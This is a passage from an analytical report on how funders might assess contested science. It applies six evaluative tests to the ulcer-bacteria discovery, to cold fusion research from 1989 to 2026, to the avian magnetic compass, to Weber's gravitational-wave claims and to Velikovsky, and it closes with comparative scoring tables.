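*The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (Weintraub, 2010) tells the popular version of what happened next, in which an obscure doctor knew of a simple cure and the medical elite "didn't want to hear otherwise". The title is wrong that Marshall gave himself an ulcer, but parts of the story are true. In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterological Society turned down Marshall's report for its annual meeting, although it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions. The Lancet received negative reviews of the 1984 paper and did not accept it at once. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) quotes Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, who heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought, "This guy is a madman." David Forman, a cancer researcher, called one of Marshall's claims a "totally crazy hypothesis".

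Both men had been rude about the theory, but they then investigated it. Blaser became one of the leading researchers on the bacterium. Forman thought the hypothesis worth disproving, but concluded from his own research that the infection was a major factor in stomach cancer as well as in ulcers.

Microbiologists were quicker than gastroenterologists to take the work seriously. Marshall presented his results at an international workshop in Brussels in 1983, where researchers on similar bacteria took a strong interest. Several went home and found the organism in their own patients with gastritis and ulcers. They could check for it with a microscope, and they had no favourite theory of ulcers to defend. Thagard thinks gastroenterologists took the work more seriously once microbiologists had confirmed part of it.

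Gastroenterologists had better reasons to doubt the bacterial theory than popular accounts suggest. Acid-reducing treatment healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine. Ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, which suggested that acid was not the whole explanation, but the high healing rate was still good evidence that acid mattered. The bacteria might have just settled in tissue that was already damaged, and most infected people never develop an ulcer. Thagard describes the mid-1980s evidence that the bacterium caused ulcers as "meager", and says that even gastroenterologists interested in the theory disliked hearing it pushed so hard at conferences before anyone had done the necessary experiments.

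Marshall and Warren did their early studies with their hospitals' own resources but soon had outside funding. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, two drug companies and others funded the larger treatment trial that began in 1985. Government funders in the United States and Canada were slower to see the importance of the work.

### The trials that critics had asked for

Doctors needed to know whether killing the bacteria would cure the ulcers. In the trial that began in 1985, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to take either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, which acts against the bacteria. Each patient also took either an antibiotic or a placebo. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61% of those who still did. Within a year, ulcers had returned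 in 21% of the patients free of infection and 84% of the others.

These percentages are for patients grouped by whether the bacteria had gone, not by their randomly assigned treatment, so some other difference between the patients could explain part of the gap. Critics also objected that bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining. Bismuth darkens the stools too, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting.

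Other groups answered the objection about bismuth by leaving it out. In an Austrian trial from 1993, ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug but in 2% of those who also took two antibiotics. Independent teams had been publishing similar results since 1987. Researchers in Houston found that patients whose ulcers healed on an acid-reducing drug alone all remained infected, and 95% of them had another ulcer within two years.

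In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel of 14 experts who had not taken sides. After hearing 22 speakers, some of them sceptical, the panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. A few researchers still objected in 1995 that nobody had produced an ulcer by infecting a healthy animal or person. But doctors accept that microbes cause other diseases, such as leprosy, without that kind of evidence, and curing a disease by killing a microbe is also strong evidence that the microbe causes it. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for what the Nobel Assembly (2005) called a "remarkable and unexpected discovery".

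Marshall at first expected gastroenterologists to accept the theory quickly. Discouraged by their reaction, he decided that acceptance would take a new generation. But many gastroenterologists already in the field changed their minds once the trials were done, although Thagard notes that ordinary practitioners were much slower to change their prescriptions.

### The six tests in 1954 and 1984

A funder in 1954 would have found little in the bacterial theory's favour. It failed the growth test because other researchers could not reproduce Turck's or Rosenow's results. It did badly on specialist engagement because hardly anyone was still discussing it. On the fit test, most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there, although several researchers had reported finding them. Standing was inconclusive, because trained medical researchers had supported the theory but Palmer,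 a prominent specialist, had just published seemingly strong evidence against it. The response-to-failure test hardly applied, because so few supporters remained.

Only the intermediate-result test clearly supported more work. A researcher could have proposed to look for spiral bacteria with a silver stain in patients with and without ulcers, and to drop the idea if the two groups did not differ. To see the value of this, the funder would have needed advice from someone who knew about stains, who might not have been a gastroenterologist. The poor results on the other tests would have been a fair reason to limit spending, but not to refuse a small study. They also didn't show that the theory was crackpot, since other people had been able to repeat the experiments and expose its failures.

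The theory would have done much better in 1984. Marshall and Warren had a clear intermediate test ahead of them. If ulcers came back just as often after the bacteria had gone, the theory would be in doubt. Specialists were already engaging with the work. Some reviewed it harshly, and others looked for the bacteria themselves. The theory had also begun to pass the growth test, because people outside Perth could find the organism.

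The fit test gave a mixed result. Researchers had now grown bacteria from the stomach, so the old belief that nothing could live there was no longer a strong objection. But nobody yet knew how the bacteria survived the acid (they make ammonia, which neutralises it) or how they produced ulcers. Warren was an established pathologist, but Marshall, the theory's most visible advocate, had been training in gastroenterology only since 1981, so a funder who gave much weight to standing would have marked the theory down.

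The result of the response-to-failure test depended on where the funder looked. When pigs did not become ill, Marshall kept his theory and found another way to check it. In print, he and Warren were careful about what an association could prove, and their paper in The Lancet set out its methods and results. At conferences, however, Marshall sounded far more certain, and someone who had only heard him speak might well have taken him for a crank.

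## Cold fusion, 1989 to 2026: respected scientists, testable claims and no reproducible effect

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah, announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had better credentials than Barry Marshall had when he started work on ulcers, and other laboratories could check their claim far sooner than geologists could check continental drift. Nobody has since found a way to produce the effect reliably, although a small group of researchers still think it is real.

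Fleischmann and Pons ran an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) in place of ordinary hydrogen. The current drove deuterium into an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported that some of their cells gave off more heat than the electricity and any chemical reaction could supply, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

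### What one watt of fusion implies

Physicists had studied the fusion of deuterium for decades and knew what it produces. The figures below come from the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the report of a panel that advised the US Department of Energy.

| Products of the fusion | Usual share | Energy released (MeV) | Fusions per second for one watt |
|---|---|---|---|
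| Helium-3 and a neutron | About half | 3.27 | 1.9 million million |
| Tritium and a proton | About half | 4.03 | 1.5 million million |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | About 1 in 10 million | 23.85 | 0.26 million million |

An MeV, a unit of energy used in nuclear physics, is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One fusion of the first kind releases about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so producing one watt, or one joule per second, takes about 1.9 trillion of them every second. With the usual even split between the first two reactions, a one-watt cell would give off roughly 850 billion neutrons a second. Neutrons pass easily through glass and water, and detectors can count them one at a time, so they should have been much easier to notice than the heat. A Caltech physicist said of the two chemists that "if it were true, they'd both be dead." They did report some neutrons, but only about a billionth of the number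 needed to match their heat.

The panel calculated that even if palladium favoured the second reaction, which makes no neutrons directly, the newly formed tritium nuclei would hit the surrounding deuterium and fuse with some of it, releasing about 100 million neutrons a second for each watt. The third reaction makes no neutrons, but its gamma rays are easy to detect.

It was also hard to explain how the nuclei could fuse. They repel each other and must come within about a hundred-thousandth of a nanometre to fuse. In palladium, the closest deuterium nuclei are about 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice the distance between the two nuclei in an ordinary deuterium molecule. The panel calculated that even in those molecules, a quantity of deuterium as heavy as the Sun would produce one fusion a year. The reported results required a rate at least 10⁴⁰ times higher. Explaining the missing radiation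 required a second unknown process that changed what fusion produces. The panel called the two claims "separate and equally surprising", so good evidence for one would not have established the other.

### April 1989: worth a quick test

The announcement came out of a dispute over priority. Fleischmann and Pons had sent the Department of Energy a funding proposal in 1988, and one of its reviewers, Steven Jones of Brigham Young University, was doing similar experiments. According to New Energy Times (2016), a site that collects documents on the subject, the resulting conflict pushed the two chemists to go public. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, a 2023 essay defending the field, reports that the two teams had agreed to publish together in Nature and that the Utah press conference was eight days later. Fleischmann and Pons published a preliminary note that spring but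 no full paper until early 1990.

The Utah group's lack of controls was more serious than its press conference, because a funder can learn very little from a press conference about whether a result is right. The obvious control is an identical cell filled with ordinary water, which contains hardly any deuterium. If that cell also seems to produce extra heat, the measurement is probably wrong. The panel's table of experiments lists "none" under controls for the Utah group. The four other groups that published reports of excess heat had all run some sort of control, as had ten of the 13 that found no excess heat.

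The nuclear evidence also had problems. When water captures a neutron, it emits a gamma ray of about 2.2 MeV. According to the Breakthrough Institute essay, the chemists' original manuscript showed a peak at about 2.5 MeV, and the published version showed it at 2.2 after somebody pointed out the discrepancy at a seminar. MIT scientists then objected that the peak was too narrow for the detector and lacked a feature that real gamma rays produce. Fleischmann and Pons replied by publishing the full spectrum, with the peak back near 2.5 MeV. They blamed the earlier figure on a scaling formula and maintained that the peak came from some nuclear reaction. The advisory panel concluded that the peak was an artifact of the apparatus.

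An outsider in April 1989 would have known little of this. The claim looked excellent on the intermediate-result test, since anyone with an electrolytic cell and a neutron detector could try to disprove it. Specialists quickly engaged with it, and some tried to repeat the experiment within hours of the announcement. It was too early to apply the growth test or to say much about how the two men responded to failure. The claim did very badly on the fit test. The two men had high standing, but not in the subject that half of the evidence depended on. The physicist Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate and a defender of the field, acknowledged that neither man had expertise in nuclear measurements (Josephson (2012), in *Cold fusion*).

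These results justified paying for a quick check, but the University of Utah wanted much more. Its president told a congressional committee that $25 million to $40 million would be an appropriate federal contribution to a $100 million cold fusion institute, as Physics Today reported in December 1989. By the time of the hearing, Fleischmann and Pons had withdrawn their own proposal from the Department of Energy. Even if they were right, the institute could have waited a few months for other laboratories to detect the neutrons.

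### November 1989: what the panel found

The panel estimated that American laboratories spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments that year. It visited some of the laboratories, studied published and unpublished results, and reported in November. It had reached much the same view in a draft by July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*.

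Of the 18 groups with papers published or on the way, 13 had found no excess heat. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021), a later summary for the department, gives the same count. That count alone makes the results look more lopsided than they were, because the panel also listed unpublished work in which 11 groups had seen extra heat or sudden bursts in at least some cells and 13 had not. Many of these unpublished results were preliminary, but a funder who only counted laboratories would have found a substantial minority reporting heat.

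The heat measurements were less reliable than they looked, because most of the groups that reported excess heat used open cells. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which escape from an open cell and carry energy away. The experimenter has to add that energy back when calculating the heat balance, at a rate of 1.527 volts times the current. A hypothetical cell running at 5 volts and 1 amp uses 5 watts, of which about 1.5 should leave with the gases. If a quarter of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases almost 0.4 watts as heat, and the experimenter records an excess of nearly 8% of the input. If all of it recombines, the apparent excess is about 30%. Utah reported excesses of up to 111%, but the other four published groups reported between 2% and 30%. The panel did not show that recombination explained these results, but it found that most people who used closed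 cells, where all the gas recombines by design and no correction is needed, saw no excess heat.

No group found fusion products in quantities that matched the heat it reported, and their absence was stronger evidence than the disputed heat. Another team at the University of Utah, led by Michael Salamon, put detectors in Pons's own laboratory and saw no neutrons above background in 67 hours and no gamma rays from fusion in more than 800 hours. On its visits, the panel never saw a cell that was said to be producing excess heat at the time. When groups that reported heat sent their cells or materials to other laboratories, the effect usually did not appear there.

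Supporters attributed the failures to differences in the palladium or the heavy water, electrodes of the wrong size, too little time or current, unknown impurities, or special conditions on the metal's surface. Any of these might matter in a real experiment, but the panel compared them with the results and found no pattern. Groups had reported heat with palladium from many sources, with currents lower than those in many failed attempts, and sometimes within a few hours. The panel also noted that this reasoning let supporters discount any good experiment that found nothing as "merely not working for unknown reasons".

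Some supporters proposed that the energy went directly into vibrations of the metal, producing no radiation. The panel answered that this still did not account for the helium or tritium that fusion should produce. A new explanation after a failure is not in itself a bad sign, since Arthur Holmes's new mechanism for continental drift gave other people something to calculate. But the early explanations for cold fusion mostly reduced what other people could check.

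By November, the claim had failed its own intermediate test. Specialists had examined it thoroughly, and most were unconvinced. It was also failing the test of response to failure, and it looked weak on the growth test because the people who did see heat could not produce it on demand. Its conflict with established physics now counted more heavily than in April because there was no solid result to set against it. The claim's standing had changed in about seven months, more because of how supporters handled failed replications than because of the press conference.

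Even so, the panel did not claim to have disproved cold fusion. It admitted that calibration errors alone could not explain some of the reported bursts of heat. It recommended against special funding or a research centre but was sympathetic to "modest support for carefully focused and cooperative experiments", a position that seems about right given the evidence.

### 2004: fifteen years of additional data

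In late 2003 a group of scientists asked the Department of Energy to look again at cold fusion. James Decker, deputy director of its Office of Science, agreed, and said there might be "some interesting science here", according to Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion*. Supporters, who by then usually called the subject low-energy nuclear reactions, wrote a summary of their best evidence, which nine reviewers judged by mail. Nine other reviewers spent a day hearing from six research groups.

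Supporters now claimed more specifically that deuterium fused into helium-4, that the metal absorbed the energy as heat, and that the amounts of heat and helium agreed. This addressed the panel's old complaint about missing products and gave critics something to measure. But the evidence was thin. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) records helium in five of 16 cases where cells seemed to produce excess heat, usually at levels close to the background. Air contains helium, so a small leak could have produced the same reading. In the 1920s, two German chemists had announced that palladium turned hydrogen into helium, but they later traced the helium to the air.

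The reviewers split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real. Two-thirds of those who commented on whether the experiments showed nuclear reactions found the evidence inconclusive, one reviewer was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced. The supporters had written that they could reproduce the heat "at will when the proper conditions are reproduced". Most reviewers, including some who accepted that the heat was real, answered that the effects were not repeatable and had grown no larger in over a decade.

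None of the 18 recommended a federal program. Nearly all thought agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals, and several added that more experiments like those of the past 15 years would probably not help. They suggested better studies of metals loaded with deuterium and a search with modern detectors for fusion in thin foils.

A funder applying the six tests in 2004 would have found one improvement since November 1989: the helium claim offered a clearer intermediate test. The field's researchers included people with good scientific records. The field still did poorly on specialist engagement because it mostly had its own meetings and journals, although the review was a serious outside examination. It did no better on fit, because the proposed mechanism needed assumptions that seriously worried the reviewers. The growth test was the most damaging, because after 15 years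 nobody could give newcomers, or even experienced laboratories, instructions that worked. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013), a summary of about eight years' work, describes palladium cells that occasionally produced heat, a result the researchers could reproduce less than 6% of the time.

### Google pays for another look

Matthew Trevithick, a program manager at Google, thought the first wave of replications might have failed for technical reasons. In 2015 he began to assemble a team, which grew to about 30 people at universities and a national laboratory and received $10 million from Google. The researchers tested three claims and, as Greshko (2019) reports in *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*, agreed from the start to publish everything, including failures.

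One was that palladium gives off excess heat if it holds at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight of its own. The team found that measuring this ratio by electrical resistance, the usual method, was prone to error, so it used X-rays to see how much the metal had swollen. It got past the threshold only twice in several dozen tests, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019).

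Another claim was that powdered metals produce heat when warmed in hydrogen gas. The team built very precise calorimeters, tested 420 samples of nickel powder and found no evidence of excess heat. The third claim came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers in the 1990s reported tritium from palladium in a pulsed electrical discharge. Thomas Schenkel's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran similar experiments for weeks at a time and found no extra tritium. Schenkel did see fusion at low energies happen at least a hundred times more often than he expected, but it was still extremely rare. The deuterium in his apparatus was also moving at speeds that correspond to millions of degrees.

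*Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, Nature, 2019) summed up the program and reported no evidence of the effect. This is strong evidence against the nickel version of cold fusion, because the team could create the conditions and measure the heat accurately. It is much weaker evidence against the palladium version, because the team rarely reached the conditions that supporters specify. But the difficulty of reaching those conditions also makes it harder to believe that so many hurried groups did so by accident in 1989.

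### Eight more teams and a 15% increase

In February 2023 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, awarded $10 million to eight projects on low-energy nuclear reactions. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reports that the agency wanted to "break the stalemate". Its director asked whether the area showed promise or whether it was possible to "conclusively show that it does not". ARPA-E's call for applications, *Exploratory Topics* (2022), limited each project to 30 months.

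ARPA-E designed the awards to address the weaknesses of earlier cold fusion research. Its *Announcement of Teaming Partner List for an upcoming Exploratory Topic* (2022) called for hypothesis-driven work that could convince the wider scientific community. One team planned to measure heat to within a microwatt while also looking for neutrons and gamma rays. The 1989 panel had complained that most experimenters failed to do both together. Texas Tech University received $1.15 million, partly to detect nuclear products for the other teams, according to ARPA-E (2025). This means the researchers hoping for a result don't make all the measurements themselves.

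*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) describes the field as enjoying "a modest renaissance" and mentions government funding in the United States and the European Union. But a grant is evidence only that a funder thought the question worth asking. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* reported a thriving research program in a different process, which uses exotic atoms and will not solve the energy crisis either.

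The most prominent positive result of recent years came from Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the Google team's paper. In August 2025 his group at the University of British Columbia reported in Nature that electrochemistry could increase the rate of fusion. Its benchtop particle accelerator fires fast deuterium ions into one side of a piece of palladium, where some fuse with deuterium already in the metal, a reaction physicists have known about since 1934. The researchers counted neutrons until the rate leveled off, then switched on an electrochemical cell that pushed more deuterium into the palladium from the other side. The rate rose by about 15% (Physics World, *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025).

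With more deuterium in the metal, the beam hits more of it. The ions supply the energy the nuclei need to fuse, whereas Fleischmann and Pons had no beam. The machine produces about a billionth of a watt of fusion power for 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. By the arithmetic above, that is around 1,700 fusions a second, far too few to detect as heat but enough to count from their neutrons. In 1989 the two chemists reported the reverse, plenty of heat and hardly any neutrons. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, calls the new experiments "nothing like those of Fleischmann and Pons".

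Other recent work also concerns fusion triggered from outside the metal. In August 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026), which held one of the eight ARPA-E awards, described a way to trigger deuterium fusion inside a metal at room temperature with alpha particles from a radioactive source. The process emits neutrons and protons at exactly the energies that textbooks predict. In the same month, Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, reported on an experiment suggesting that the surrounding metal matters when deuterium fuses. This work gives some support to defenders' long-standing argument that nuclei may behave differently in a solid than in a hot gas, but it falls far short of showing that fusion in a metal can produce watts of heat with no radiation.

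### Did stigma drive out the people who could have found it?

Defenders of cold fusion say the evidence is poor because scientists made the subject disreputable. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in May 1989, eight of the nine main speakers declared cold fusion dead, and one spoke of the "incompetence and perhaps delusion" of the two chemists. Michael McKubre, who spent years on the experiments at the research institute SRI International, complains that scientists dismissed the subject "within 40 days" (quoted in Cottier, *What Is Cold Fusion?*). The philosopher Huw Price calls what followed a reputation trap, in which taking the idea seriously damages a scientist's reputation, so competent people stay away, and the work that remains gives everyone else more reason to look down on the subject. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) applies the lesson to warnings about catastrophic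 technology, where wrongly dismissing a claim could do extreme harm.

Cold fusion research carried a stigma. Google's team worked so secretly that some members of Berlinguette's research group did not know about the project. According to the Breakthrough Institute essay, whose author belonged to one of the ARPA-E teams, the Department of Energy funded no project on the subject between the 2004 review and 2023, although its reviewers had been willing to consider good proposals. The essay does not give the number of good proposals the department received.

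The argument works less well for 1989, when most of the damaging results came in. Trained physicists and chemists rushed to try the experiment that spring because success would have made them famous. Hans-Stephan Bosch, a fusion physicist in Germany, told Greshko that his team found nothing, published its work and closed the topic. Defenders can fairly reply that many of these attempts were too quick or didn't pack enough deuterium into the metal. They can also point to faults in particular replications. The essay describes an attempt to repeat a neutron experiment with titanium in which the team left an oxide layer on nearly all its samples, which would have kept the deuterium out. These objections weaken the evidence against cold fusion without adding evidence for it.

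Stigma may also have made the field worse at finding its own mistakes. In a 1994 passage quoted in ScienceBlogs' *Is cold fusion feasible?* (2016), the physicist David Goodstein wrote that cold fusion researchers saw themselves as "a community under siege" and rarely criticised one another, for fear of helping their opponents. If he was right, honest people could have come to behave in ways this report calls crackpot partly because of how others treated them. A funder would still have to judge that conduct, whoever was to blame for it.

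Some researchers did correct themselves. Jones's group at Brigham Young University and its partners at Los Alamos had reported bursts of neutrons from titanium. They withdrew the claim after a later replication failed, and they blamed a faulty detector. Almost ten years later Jones reported neutrons again, though the essay's author concedes that very few people are likely to have read that paper.

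## Do the tests separate good programs from bad? The cases compared

Continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers turned out to be right, so cold fusion is the only wrong case so far. With just one wrong case, a reader could easily mistake a peculiarity of cold fusion for a mark of bad programs in general. Three shorter cases make the comparison fairer: a right idea that biologists dismissed for about a century, a wrong claim by a respected physicist, and a wrong theory from a bestselling book.

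### Birds, gravitational waves and a wandering planet

In 1859 Alexander von Middendorff suggested that migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Twenty years later, as Gradowski recounts, the biologist August Weismann dismissed the idea in Nature as "absurd" and "magical". By the 1960s biologists had better reasons for doubt. They knew of no sense organ for magnetism, and the field seemed too weak for an animal to detect. Researchers had also discovered that birds steer by the sun and stars, so a magnetic compass seemed unnecessary. Several people had looked for the sense anyway, for example by attaching magnets to homing pigeons, and had found no convincing sign of it.

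In 1966 Friedrich Merkel and his doctoral student Wolfgang Wiltschko, in Frankfurt, published an experiment on European robins, which try to set off in their migratory direction even in a cage. When the researchers turned magnetic north with electric coils, the robins changed direction to match. Other laboratories could not get birds to choose a direction without a view of the sky. *The discovery of the use of magnetic navigational information* (Wiltschko and Wiltschko, 2021) attributes this partly to how the data were analyzed. A robin hopped only slightly more often on the perches facing the right way, so a single night's activity looked random. The pattern appeared when researchers reduced each night to one heading and compared many nights.

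Wallraff, a critic who had published negative results, borrowed the Frankfurt cage and found that robins did choose their migratory direction without the stars. Another sceptic, Emlen, took part in joint experiments in which birds followed a 120-degree shift in magnetic north. Biologists have since found a magnetic compass in more than 20 bird species, although they still don't fully understand how it works.

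Joseph Weber, a physicist in Maryland, claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's general relativity. His detectors were aluminium bars, and he looked for signals that two widely separated bars registered at the same time. Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) reports that Weber found about 1,000 times as many signals as calculations from relativity implied. Other physicists built similar detectors. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that one team had found nothing in 18 days and Anthony Tyson of Bell Labs nothing in three months.

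Six experiments failed to confirm Weber's signals. His critics exchanged data and programs, and fed pulses of known energy into their detectors to check that the detectors would register a real signal. Weber admitted a programming error that had created false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two sets of data taken four hours apart. By 1975 physicists agreed that he had not detected gravitational waves, but he defended his results until he died in 2000.

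Velikovsky, who claimed that Venus had passed close to the Earth, was a psychoanalyst working from myths and ancient texts. The Nation's *From Visionary to the Fringe*, a review of Michael Gordin's history of the affair, describes how Velikovsky sent astronomers an anti-Newtonian pamphlet in 1946 and asked them to do experiments that would confirm his ideas. The astronomer Harlow Shapley told him that if the theory were true, neither of them would be on Earth to discuss it. Velikovsky published *Worlds in Collision* in 1950 anyway. He defended his methods by saying he was a historian, not a scientist, yet claimed that his findings would revolutionise science, which let him avoid the standards of both subjects.

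### Scores at an early date

The table uses only what an outsider could have known at the date given. "Too early" means the outsider had little or no evidence to judge by. Several of the scores are debatable.

| Case | Intermediate results | Specialist engagement | Response to failure | Fit | Standing | Growth | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift, 1915 | Pass | Too early | Too early | Mixed | Mixed | Too early | Legitimate, right |
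| Ulcer bacteria, 1984 | Pass | Pass | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Pass | Legitimate, right |
| Bird compass, 1968 | Pass | Pass | Too early | Fail | Mixed | Fail | Legitimate, right |
| Weber's waves, 1970 | Pass | Pass | Too early | Mixed | Pass | Too early | Legitimate, wrong |
| Cold fusion, April 1989 | Pass | Pass | Too early | Fail | Mixed | Too early | Conduct got worse; almost certainly wrong |
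| Velikovsky, 1950 | Mixed | Mixed | Fail | Fail | Fail | Too early | Crackpot, wrong |

Only Velikovsky scores clearly worse than the others. The bird compass in 1968 looks slightly worse than cold fusion in April 1989, because other laboratories had already failed to get similar results. A funder who added up the scores would have preferred Weber to the three programs that were right, except possibly the ulcer work.

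None of the six cases is a crackpot program whose central claim was right. The closest example is a pair of successful predictions by Velikovsky, which also show that a successful prediction can be weak evidence for the theory behind it.

### Predictions, and what happens when they fail

Five of the six programs clearly named a result that could count against them, and three of those five were right. Cold fusion was the easiest of the six to check. The intermediate-result test therefore does little to separate the right programs from the wrong ones.

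Velikovsky made predictions too, and some came true. In a lecture at Princeton in October 1953, he said Jupiter probably sends out radio noise, and in April 1955 two astronomers announced that they had detected it by chance. He had also written in 1950 that the surface of Venus must be very hot. Most astronomers expected it to be only a little warmer than the Earth, but by 1961 they had measured almost 600 kelvin (more than 300°C). In a letter to *Science*, *On the Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus*, Bargmann and Motz (1962) credited him with both predictions and urged scientists to re-examine his other conclusions, although they disagreed with his theories. *more velikovsky paraphernalia* (2012) describes a list his supporters circulated in 1971 claiming at least eight confirmed predictions.

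These successes were surprising, so they should count as some evidence for Velikovsky's theory. But the list was drawn from a book and various letters, lectures and articles, and it means little without a count of his failed predictions. He was also right about Jupiter for the wrong reason. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, he thought the radio noise came from an atmosphere disturbed by the expulsion of Venus, but it comes from Jupiter's strong magnetic field and the charged particles trapped in it. And he had called the noise only probable, so its absence would have done little damage to his theory. A funder should ask what the researchers would give up if a prediction failed.

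How people behave after a failure is more informative, though offering an excuse does not by itself distinguish good programs from bad. The Frankfurt group blamed other people's cages and statistics, much as cold fusion's supporters blamed other people's palladium. The difference appeared when critics acted on the explanations. Wallraff used the Frankfurt cage and got the same result as the group, but when laboratories that reported excess heat sent their cells to others, the heat usually failed to appear.

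Critics could also test Weber's explanations. He said they were using the wrong method of analysis, so they applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. He suggested that his bars might store energy and release it when a wave arrived. Ronald Drever's group tested this by feeding pulses too weak to detect into its own detector for two months, and none of them became detectable. Weber's program counts as legitimate, even though he never accepted the result, because other people could discover that he was wrong. Collins and colleagues also count his defeated claims as science, but they do so because of his intentions, which are harder for a funder to judge than his conduct.

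The response-to-failure test therefore works best applied to a whole program. A stubborn founder is a bad sign, but a less serious one if critics have enough information to show that the founder is wrong. The test's drawback is that in four of the six cases, an outsider at the early date had almost nothing to judge.

### Four kinds of engagement

Specialists can notice a claim, criticise it in detail, try to confirm it independently, or use it in their own work. The specialist-engagement test does not distinguish between these four responses, but the three long cases differ mainly in the last two.

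| | Continental drift | Ulcer bacteria | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | From 1912, and more widely after 1924 | 1983 | March 1989 |
| Detailed criticism | By the mid-1920s | 1983–84 | Within weeks |
| Independent confirmation | Partial in the 1920s, much stronger from the 1950s | The bacterium in 1983, the cure from 1987 | Scattered reports of heat, but no reliable method |
| Use in other work | Some in the 1920s, little in the 1940s, general in the 1960s | In recommended treatment by 1994 | Hardly any outside the group of supporters |

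Attention is almost no help in telling good programs from bad. According to a book review published by the American Physical Society, Velikovsky got a hearing from Albert Einstein and from Harry Hess, the geologist whose idea about the ocean floor later helped to establish continental drift. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 246 publications on cold fusion in 1989 and 320 in 1990, but only 20 in 2001. Publications on polywater, a supposed new form of water, rose to 132 in 1970 and fell to five in 1974. The early literature on pulsars also grew very quickly, so a rapid rise does not identify a bad field. A funder can recognise the pattern only after the decline, which is too late to be useful.

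Criticism shows that a claim is clear enough to attack and that specialists think it worth criticizing, but not that it is right. Independent confirmation is much stronger evidence that a claim is true, and a fair attempt to confirm it is useful even if the attempt fails.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, found a way to measure something close to use. For each of eight fields they drew a network that linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They then fitted the equation

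links = *A* × (authors)^α

where *A* is a constant for the field. If α is above 1, the average author gains collaborators as the field grows. In cosmology's theory of inflation α was 1.38, so doubling the number of authors raised the number of links per author by about 30%. Seven fields had values between 1.05 and 1.38. Cold fusion had 0.99, with a margin of error of 0.02, which means that newcomers did not make the field any more connected. Bettencourt and Kaiser think this is because it remained a collection of small, separate efforts with few shared concepts or techniques.

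This is one of the few attempts to quantify the growth test, but the result depends on a single failed field. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) suggested that policymakers could use such changes as a signal that a new field had formed. It analysed nine fields, seven from the earlier study, and added no new failures. The signal also comes late. Quantum computing did not become more connected until 1994 or 1995, so a funder relying on this measure in 1990 would have grouped it with cold fusion. Stigma could also keep a network sparse by discouraging people from joining.

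Weber's work shows that a method can be useful even if the claim it was meant to support is false. His 1970 paper received 149 citations and his 1976 defence only 14, three of them his own. But physicists reviewing the field in 1978 called his aluminium bar the prototype of nearly all recent detectors. In *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, Lindley reports Tyson's view that the failure of Weber's claims pushed other researchers to try harder. In 2016 physicists announced a detection made with much larger instruments that work on a different principle. A funder who backed Weber in 1970 would therefore have helped to start a field, even though the result they paid for was wrong.

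### Fit, standing and growth

The fit test helps predict whether a claim is true, but it sometimes fails. Cold fusion, Weber's signals and Velikovsky's planets all conflicted with established physics, and all were wrong. But a magnetic compass in birds also looked impossible, and no known force seemed strong enough to move continents, yet both the compass and continental drift turned out to be real.

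One way to improve it is to ask whether critics can point to something that should be there but isn't. A watt of cold fusion should have released huge numbers of neutrons. Lindley notes that Weber's signals would have required many nearby events on the scale of supernovae. Velikovsky's catastrophes should have left traces all over the world, but velikovsky.info lists a 1984 article showing that evidence from ash, tree rings and Greenland ice did not support them. Critics of continental drift and of the bird compass more often objected that nobody knew how either could work.

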